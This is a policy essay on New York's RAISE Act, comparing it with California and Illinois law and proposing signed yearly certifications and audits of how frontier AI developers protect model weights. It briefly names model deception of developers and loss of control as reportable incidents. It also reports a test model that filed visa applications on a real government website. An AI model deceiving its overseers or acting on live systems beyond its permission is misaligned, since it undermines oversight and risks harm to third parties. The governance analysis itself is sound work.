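The act defines a *critical safety incident* as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without authority, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

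Suppose that in March 2027 intruders copy the weights of a developer's best unreleased model, and nobody is hurt. The theft fits none of the four descriptions, so the developer doesn't have to tell DIGIT. If the thieves use the model eight months later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the theft becomes reportable. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that the theft led to the death, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did. The developer would first have to find out which model the attackers used, and by then other criminals might have copies too.

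Part 500's reporting rule is broader than the one for frontier AI developers, so DFS could learn within three days that a few thousand Social Security numbers were stolen from a bank but never learn that a frontier model was stolen.

The original act's list of incidents included theft, accidental release and "escape" of model weights, according to Jones Walker, and did not require that anyone be hurt. An incident had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the theft of a powerful model would easily have met that test. The legislature removed this broader coverage when it brought the act closer to California's law, which has the same death-or-injury condition as the amended act.

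A developer might see thousands of failed break-in attempts a week, and reporting every suspicious login would bury the serious cases. That is a reason to keep failed attempts and trivial access off the list of reportable incidents, but it doesn't explain why the successful copying of a model's complete weights should be reportable only after a death or injury.

A developer could close the gap for itself by promising in its framework to report any theft of weights, because keeping a theft secret would then violate the act. DIGIT could try to close it for all developers by adding a reporting requirement under section 1429. That requirement would be easier to defend in court than a signed certification, because a report of a theft is plainly information about safety.

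### Strong models below the threshold

The act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The amount of computing used is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer that finds better training methods can build a stronger model with fewer operations.

A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a single model above the threshold. Infobae names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that must register.

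A large developer's strongest model may not be covered. Suppose the developer trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a year later uses better methods to train model B with 6 × 10^25. Model B is stronger, but only A counts as a frontier model. The developer must register and publish a framework, but the framework has to protect only A's weights. If someone steals B and uses it to kill people, even the narrow duty to report doesn't apply.

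Developers usually write one set of security rules for all their valuable models, so B may be just as safe in practice. If the published framework covers B, the Attorney General could argue that breaking a promise about B violates the act. The developer could answer that the act defines a framework as a plan for catastrophic risks, and defines those risks as coming from frontier models. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

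A model's total includes the operations used in later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Mondaq notes that the original act also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation. If a developer spent 5 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 10^25 on a small one that learned most of what the large one can do, it could apparently count only the 10^25 for the small model.

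A lower threshold would cover more models, and the European Union's AI Act uses one that is a tenth of New York's. But a lower threshold would also cover older and weaker models that pose little danger, and better training methods would eventually allow developers to build capable models that fall below it too. DIGIT can recommend changes in its yearly report, but only the legislature can change the definition.

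### California's vetoed certification

California nearly required a signed statement two years before New York's act takes effect. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations.

Early versions of the bill required each developer to send a new state agency an annual certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Some opponents warned that this could send AI developers to prison. Under California law a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false, so an honest mistake wouldn't have been a crime. Wiener still responded to the warnings in August 2024 by removing the perjury clause, which eliminated the bill's only criminal penalties.

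DFS had done much the same in 2016, when it removed the threat of criminal penalties from its money-laundering rule but kept the certification. SB 1047 also kept its signature requirement. The version the legislature passed required developers to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the same senior officer. The officer had to assess the harm the model could cause and the risk that the developer's safety plan wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The statement also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests used.

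That last requirement would have given California an account of the evidence, which DFS doesn't routinely get from banks that certify compliance. Under SB 1047, an officer who had reviewed no evidence would have had to admit it or invent a review, and an invented review is easier to disprove than a general claim of compliance. The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His stated objections did not include the signature requirement. Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

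### What California and Illinois require now

New York modeled its RAISE Act amendments on California's SB 53. The two laws have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and neither requires an officer to certify compliance. Unlike New York's amended act, California's law protects whistleblowers, and it gives developers 15 days to report an incident rather than 72 hours.

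Illinois adopted the same definitions and thresholds in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, also requires a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary and sends the full report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

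Sending the full report to the state prevents a company from keeping a bad assessment to itself, as it could under both Part 500 and the Pentagon's old system. An Illinois auditor who finds forty accounts without hardware tokens will have to include that finding in a report that the Attorney General can read.

TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is fair for parts of the framework, since two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer assessed a biological risk properly. They should agree much more often about who can copy the weights, at least if the framework contains a specific promise about it. But the audit gives developers another reason to avoid making such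 promises.

New York's amended act does not require an audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, although WTOP News also reports that it requires a single audit at that point. The act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois audit has no equivalent in New York or California.

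Neither the official summary of the bill, in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, nor the law firms' accounts mention an officer's certification, though summaries sometimes leave out who has to sign a form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Senior officer signs a yearly compliance statement | Yes | No | No | None reported |
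| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights reportable before anyone is hurt | If it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | No | No | Probably not |

The Illinois ban on false statements about frameworks starts in January 2027, a year before the state requires a framework. It should still have some effect in that first year, because the same developers will already have published frameworks for California and New York.

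### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order can't override state law as an act of Congress can. In late November 2026, Crowell & Moring and Legal 500 still expected New York's act to take effect on 1 January.

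Congress could pass a law that replaces the states' rules or adds to them. Crowell & Moring writes that concern about AI's harms has helped produce congressional majorities that promise federal legislation.

No federal law requires a frontier developer's executives to certify how they protect model weights. A developer with Pentagon contracts may have to file the same yearly affirmation as other defence contractors, but that covers the systems holding defence information, which may be separate from those holding the weights.

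The White House has asked for faster reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. New York's act wouldn't have required a report even if it had been in force, because nobody was hurt and the model apparently hadn't deceived Anthropic.

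The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. If developers comply, this process could cover the thefts of model weights that the states leave out. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies published practices for incident handling the day after Michael's appointment, but these are voluntary.

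New York could make a federal standard binding on developers that choose it. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as New York's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's reporting rule. The developer must send DIGIT a copy of each report the standard requires, and it violates New York law if it fails to meet the standard.

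## Would a yearly signed certification work for frontier AI developers?

A yearly certification could work for frontier AI developers if it covered specific security controls and an outside auditor tested them. Signers couldn't honestly promise to keep the most capable states from stealing model weights, because developers don't yet know how to do that. The RAISE Act's fines are too small to make a large developer pay for expensive security, so most of the pressure would have to come from the audit and the signers' own legal risk.

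### Three things an officer could certify

The easiest statement to add to existing law is an officer's certification that the developer followed its own frontier AI framework, because the RAISE Act already requires developers to do so. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and compliance with a vague framework would be easier to certify.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a document that would fill this gap. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. A safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

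Frameworks also change during the year. Anthropic's public change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy lists four new versions between February and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). An officer certifying compliance with that policy for 2026 would have to cover at least five versions, including the one in force on 1 January. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for state laws may change less often.

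The second option is to certify that a fixed list of controls was in place, as banks do under Part 500. An officer or an auditor can check whether everyone with access to the weights logs in with a hardware token. RAND, an American research organisation, has published long lists of suitable measures (RAND, 2024). A later RAND report on protecting research ideas notes that the less demanding measures closely match good industry practice, so most frontier developers may already have them.

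A fixed list of specific rules is easier to enforce than broad principles, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). For security controls, the paper recommends rules that are more specific than principles but less than fully detailed, because the details matter a great deal and experts are still unsure how people will attack AI systems. "No one may copy the weights without a second person's approval" is at about that level, since an auditor can test it and the developer can still choose the software.

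The third option is to certify that the weights would withstand a given class of attacker. This is closest to what the public wants to know. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND defined five security levels (SLs) that could serve as the classes. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
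| SL1 | Amateurs | MFA, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking at random | Hardware login keys for sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
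| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights, eight independent layers |

*AI Integrity* (2026) illustrates how much harder it is to reach SL5 than SL4. An SL4 attack involves about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, while an SL5 attack can involve 1,000 people working for several years with almost $1 billion.

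SL3's many measures include NIST SP 800-171, the standard that many defence contractors wrongly claimed to meet. A company can also have nearly all the measures for a level and still fail to stop the attackers that level is meant to keep out. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, a perfect login system doesn't protect a second copy of the weights left on an unsecured server.

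#### Why an honest officer could hardly sign for SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. People trying to build it still hold that view. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard that aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its design keeps the weights in "enclaves" with no internet connection and a physical limit on how much data can leave.

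Several parts of the design don't work yet. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether encrypted links between distant data centres can keep out a state. Current AI chips also lack some of the protection the design calls for. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally aren't meant to prevent physical tampering with the hardware.

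The lower levels are easier to reach but still hard to certify. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, so an officer would need evidence that it is likely to do so. If a developer hired ten equally skilled teams to attack its systems independently and all ten failed, an eleventh such team could still have up to a 26 per cent chance of success, at 95 per cent confidence.

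Expert opinion won't settle the matter either, so two honest officers with identical systems could reach opposite conclusions. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

An officer could instead certify how far an outside team got when it tried to copy the weights with a stated budget, time limit and level of inside access. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which security projects would be most cost-effective, and writing specifications for such tests came second. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells these tests. But the paper is surely right that results will be hard to compare until developers agree on how to run the tests.

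### Which attackers do developers say they can stop?

Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its security. In May 2025 it activated protections called ASL-3 for its relevant models. The security part is meant to stop groups such as criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as most employees.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. According to the Anthropic log, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An engineer with no connection to a state who knew the monitoring system well and wanted to sell the weights might now fall outside the standard.

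Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Nine months later, the company said that some of the stronger protections it had planned might be impossible without collective action. Its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites RAND's view of SL5 as an example. The company considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

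Anthropic instead split the policy into measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. An officer could certify only the first set. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, but the goals are nonbinding, so missing one wouldn't be noncompliance.

Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's CISO and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, for contributing to the draft SL5 standard, though this doesn't imply that either endorses it. According to the draft, some of its requirements may ultimately need government involvement.

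Outside estimates of developers' security vary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says no company met SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker adds that none of this is public. If informed outsiders have to guess, they could not check an officer's claim that a company has reached SL3.

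### A model certification

The draft below adapts section 500.17(b) to large frontier developers. It combines the first two options (the developer's own promises and a fixed list of controls) and leaves the attack test to the auditor. The legislature would probably have to enact it, because DFS's power to impose such a certification by regulation is doubtful.

1. By 15 April each year, a large frontier developer must file either a certification or an acknowledgment with DIGIT for the previous calendar year. Its highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign.
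2. The certification states that the developer materially complied with the controls in clause 3 and with the security promises in each version of its frontier AI framework while that version was in force.
3. The developer must list every copy of its protected weights, require a hardware token from everyone who can reach them, and require a second person's approval before anyone copies them. It must also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them and keep access logs for two years.
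4. Protected weights are those of any frontier model, and of any other model the developer considers at least as capable, unless the developer has released them for anyone to download.
5. A failure is material if it gave someone a realistic chance to copy or alter protected weights without authority, even if nobody did. Several smaller failures can be material together.
6. A developer that can't certify must acknowledge each material failure. It must give the dates and extent of the failure, the protections that still worked, the period for which it has logs, and the date by which it fixed or will fix the problem.
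7. The signers must have enough evidence to determine whether the statement is true. The developer must keep that evidence for five years, with its reasons for treating any failure as immaterial.
8. Each year an independent auditor approved by DIGIT must test the controls and try to copy the weights. The auditor must send the full report to DIGIT and the developer on the same day.
9. A developer that discovers an error in a past filing must correct it within 30 days. A statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances is not a violation.

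Clause 5 is stricter than DFS's approach for banks, which takes account of how long a failure lasted. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so a short gap can do permanent damage.

The limit on outgoing data in clause 3 works because frontier models are large. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND reports a heated debate over such limits. Some experts thought they were extremely useful and barely affected normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The draft therefore doesn't specify a maximum speed.

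Clause 8 stops a developer from withholding a bad assessment, as MORSECORP did. Clause 9 adds the correction procedure that Part 500 lacks and keeps the RAISE Act's defence for honest and reasonable statements.

### How a developer with a known gap would fill it in

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people must approve every export of model weights. In September 2027 its security staff find a complete copy of an unreleased model on a research cluster (a group of linked computers). An engineer put it there in February for an experiment and forgot about it. Twelve employees could have copied it without anyone's approval, and the cluster had no limit on outgoing data.

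The CISO can't certify, because the twelve employees had a realistic chance to copy the weights. In April 2028 the company files this acknowledgment:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did you fail to comply with? | Our framework's promise of two-person approval, and three controls in clause 3: the list of copies, second-person approval and the limit on outgoing data |
| When? | 3 February to 20 September 2027 (229 days) |
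| How far did the failure extend? | One complete copy of one unreleased model, which 12 employees could copy alone |
| Which protections still worked? | Hardware tokens for all 12 employees, and no direct access to the cluster from the internet |
| Do you have any evidence of theft? | None in our logs, which begin on 1 May |
| Have you fixed it? | Yes. We deleted the copy on 20 September and have run a weekly search for unlisted copies since November |
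| Who signs? | The chief executive and the CISO |

The answer about theft matters most. The developer has no logs for the first 87 days because the cluster deleted them automatically. It could truthfully say it had found no evidence of theft, but this would mislead DIGIT. The form asks for the dates of the logs so that DIGIT can see how much the developer could check.

The missing logs may be a fourth failure, since clause 3 requires the developer to keep logs for two years. Their absence didn't help anyone copy the weights, so it might not be material by itself. But without the logs, the developer couldn't rule out a theft, so a cautious CISO would list the failure. The auditor would probably object if the CISO left it out.

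The company might have been able to certify if the certification had covered only its own framework and that framework had been worded more vaguely. If the certification had instead covered security against a class of attacker, the two officers would have had to judge whether it was "likely" that disgruntled employees couldn't have stolen the model, and they might well have disagreed.

### Who should see an acknowledgment?

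This acknowledgment would help attackers, because it shows what kind of mistake the company makes and which internal system to look at first. The banks' trade associations had the same worry about their own filings. The problem is more serious for AI, because DIGIT would hold a list of known weaknesses at every leading developer, and a state capable of attacking those developers could attack DIGIT instead.

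The act, as published by the New York State Senate, exempts incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use from the state's freedom of information law. It has no exemption for acknowledgments, since it doesn't require any. The freedom of information law has a general exemption for information that would endanger computer security if disclosed, but a specific one for acknowledgments would be safer.

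Under complete secrecy, a developer could acknowledge the same gap five years in a row without its customers or investors ever learning about it. The reasonable compromise is for DIGIT to publish which form each developer filed and keep the details confidential until at least a year after the repair. An attacker would learn very little from knowing only that a company had a material failure at some point last year.

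The most sensitive details could stay at the developer's office if DIGIT's staff read the evidence file there, and the acknowledgment could describe the research cluster without naming it. Anthropic's policy has a similar arrangement. The company plans to publish a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including gaps between its current security and what it recommends for the industry. In certain circumstances, outside reviewers will see a version with few or no redactions.

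### Are the fines large enough?

A company that cared only about fines would buy a security control if it cost less than the *expected penalty* for going without it:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

The RAISE Act's highest fine is $3 million, for a repeat violation. For a developer with yearly revenue of about $50 billion, that is 0.006 per cent of revenue. Order Express's $250,000 penalty was at least 3.3 per cent of its revenue, and the same share of $50 billion would be about $1.7 billion.

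Suppose the developer needs a control that costs $20 million a year. Even if detection were certain, the developer would save at least $17 million a year by paying the fine instead if the Attorney General counted one violation a year. Even if every violation drew the maximum fine, the Attorney General would have to count at least eight a year before the fines exceeded the cost of the control.

#### Thefts that leave no sign

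A developer could easily fail to detect the theft of its model, particularly when the thief is a state. Most of the DFS cases began with a break-in by criminals, who often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or moving money. A foreign intelligence agency that copies a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer still has its own copy, so nothing appears to be missing.

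RAND says most advanced hacking groups stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a state uses a particular gap to steal the weights, a 20 per cent chance that the developer notices the theft, and a 50 per cent chance that the Attorney General then finds out. Together, these give a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a theft that leads to a case. These numbers are guesses, but they show how quickly the expected penalty shrinks when a case depends on all three events.

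| How the state finds the gap | Chance of detection | Expected penalty with a $3 million fine | Expected penalty with a fine of 3.3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a theft | 0.5% | $15,000 | About $8 million |
| Through occasional inspections | 10% | $300,000 | About $170 million |
| Through a thorough yearly audit | 80% | $2.4 million | About $1.3 billion |

An audit can find the gap even if no one has exploited it. In this example, an audit makes the expected penalty 160 times as high, but with a $3 million fine, the expected penalty is still far below the control's $20 million cost. If the fine were 3.3 per cent of revenue, a 1.2 per cent chance of detection would be enough to justify that cost.

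The sums exaggerate the problem because a developer already has strong business reasons to protect its models. RAND cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, and Google wouldn't want a competitor to get the model for free. The law only needs to make up the difference between the harm a theft does to the developer and the harm it does to everyone else.

That difference is probably largest when a state steals a model in secret. If an intelligence agency uses the model to find weaknesses in power grids, the developer may not lose any customers. Fear of fines and self-interest therefore both give developers little incentive to prevent the thefts that most endanger the public.

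A signature could help because the officers' personal risk doesn't shrink as the company grows. Even at a company with $50 billion in revenue, where a $3 million fine hardly matters, a criminal record would matter to the CISO. But New York's false-filing law punishes only knowing falsehoods, so a certification without an audit would give executives a reason to avoid finding out whether the company complies.

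### The case for a signature

The RAISE Act makes the company, but no particular person, responsible for security. That matters because good security often slows research. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. Some thought at most a few dozen people should be authorized to access the weights, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or impossible. Someone inside the company has to settle that argument, and a CISO who must sign a certification in April has a good reason to take part.

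The signature would also give the CISO leverage, as it does at a bank. The CISO could use it, for example, against a research team that wants to keep unrestricted copies of the weights. This works only if the chief executive doesn't simply replace the CISO.

The evidence file would be useful if thieves used a stolen model to hurt people, because it would show which precautions the developer had considered and why it had rejected them. American courts can find a company negligent for failing to take reasonable precautions even if its whole industry fails to take them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, at a time when few tugboats had one. The act gives victims no right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

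Finally, each year the Attorney General would get a specific statement to enforce, even from a developer that had released no new model, and an audit to compare it with.

There are very few large frontier developers, whereas DFS supervises thousands of financial companies. DIGIT could therefore read every certification and every audit report.

### Objections and replies

**Developers would weaken their frameworks to make signing safe.** A chief executive facing personal liability would ask lawyers to remove every promise the company might break. Changes already made to voluntary policies show how hard this would be to police. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several shortfalls against its own policy, including a set of tests finished three days late. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which may well have been sensible but also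 made the promise easier to keep.

The minimum controls in clause 3 are the main safeguard against a developer weakening its own standard, because the developer can't edit them. Clause 2 also stops a developer from weakening a promise in November to excuse a failure in January. The acknowledgment route reduces the pressure to lower the standard, since a company that misses an ambitious target can acknowledge the miss instead of certifying falsely. Under the model certification, developers would still have little reason to promise more than the minimum.

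The form can ask for numbers and dates, as the example does, to make it harder for lawyers to fill a certification with vague phrases such as "reasonably designed" and "industry-leading". For instance, it can ask how many people could copy the weights acting alone, and when someone last checked. Schuett and colleagues think reporting requirements can be quite specific even while rules about security controls stay more general, because regulators have a clearer idea of what they want to know.

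**The certification would give false assurance.** Politicians might believe that certified weights are safe from China or Russia. People have criticised safety cases for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Kierans and colleagues describe a worse example, Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which followed formal compliance procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

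A partial reply is to have the company state plainly in the certification that its controls aren't designed to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some people will ignore the warning, but a reader who sees it every year will find it hard to claim later that the company had promised more. The auditor's attempt to copy the weights should also uncover facts that staff would prefer to overlook.

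One company can't defend itself against a state, as Gekker and colleagues also point out. They recommend that governments share secret intelligence about threats with developers and help pay for protection that a company couldn't justify commercially. A certification can't replace that help. But a state will often use ordinary mistakes if it finds them, and a company can fix those alone. For example, the forgotten copy on the research cluster would have made a foreign intelligence agency's work much easier.

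**Some controls would be hard to audit.** The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked audit methods for AI companies and their systems as the field's seventh most important priority, which suggests that good ones don't yet exist. Auditors hardly need new methods for some of the controls, such as checking logins and looking for unlisted copies of a file. Testing whether a well-funded team could steal the model weights is much harder, and the first few years of results would deserve some scepticism.

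### Alternatives to a yearly statement

With a yearly certification, the state may not learn until April 2028 about a security gap that opened in January 2027. By then, a model stolen through the gap could be more than a year old. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's permission before training a very large model. The regulator would verify the agreed security measures before granting permission. After training, the developer would have to pass further tests before releasing the model.

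The proposal is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. Its main security advantage is that the check takes place before there are any weights to steal. But it would require a regulator with far more staff and expertise than DIGIT has, and *Certified Safe* lists several unsolved problems, including how to write a complete set of requirements and how to stop a company from secretly using an unapproved model internally.

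Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding developers for good safety practices. A federal body would certify these companies and might cap their liability for a disaster, as the United States does for nuclear operators. This could encourage developers to accept inspections voluntarily, but it would also leave victims with less compensation if a certified company's model caused a catastrophe, unless the government paid the rest.

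A smaller change would address the delay without a new licensing system. The two officers could sign an extra statement before the developer starts training a frontier model, confirming that the minimum controls already work on the computers that will store the weights. The auditor could test those computers first, and the yearly filing would then show whether the controls stayed in place.
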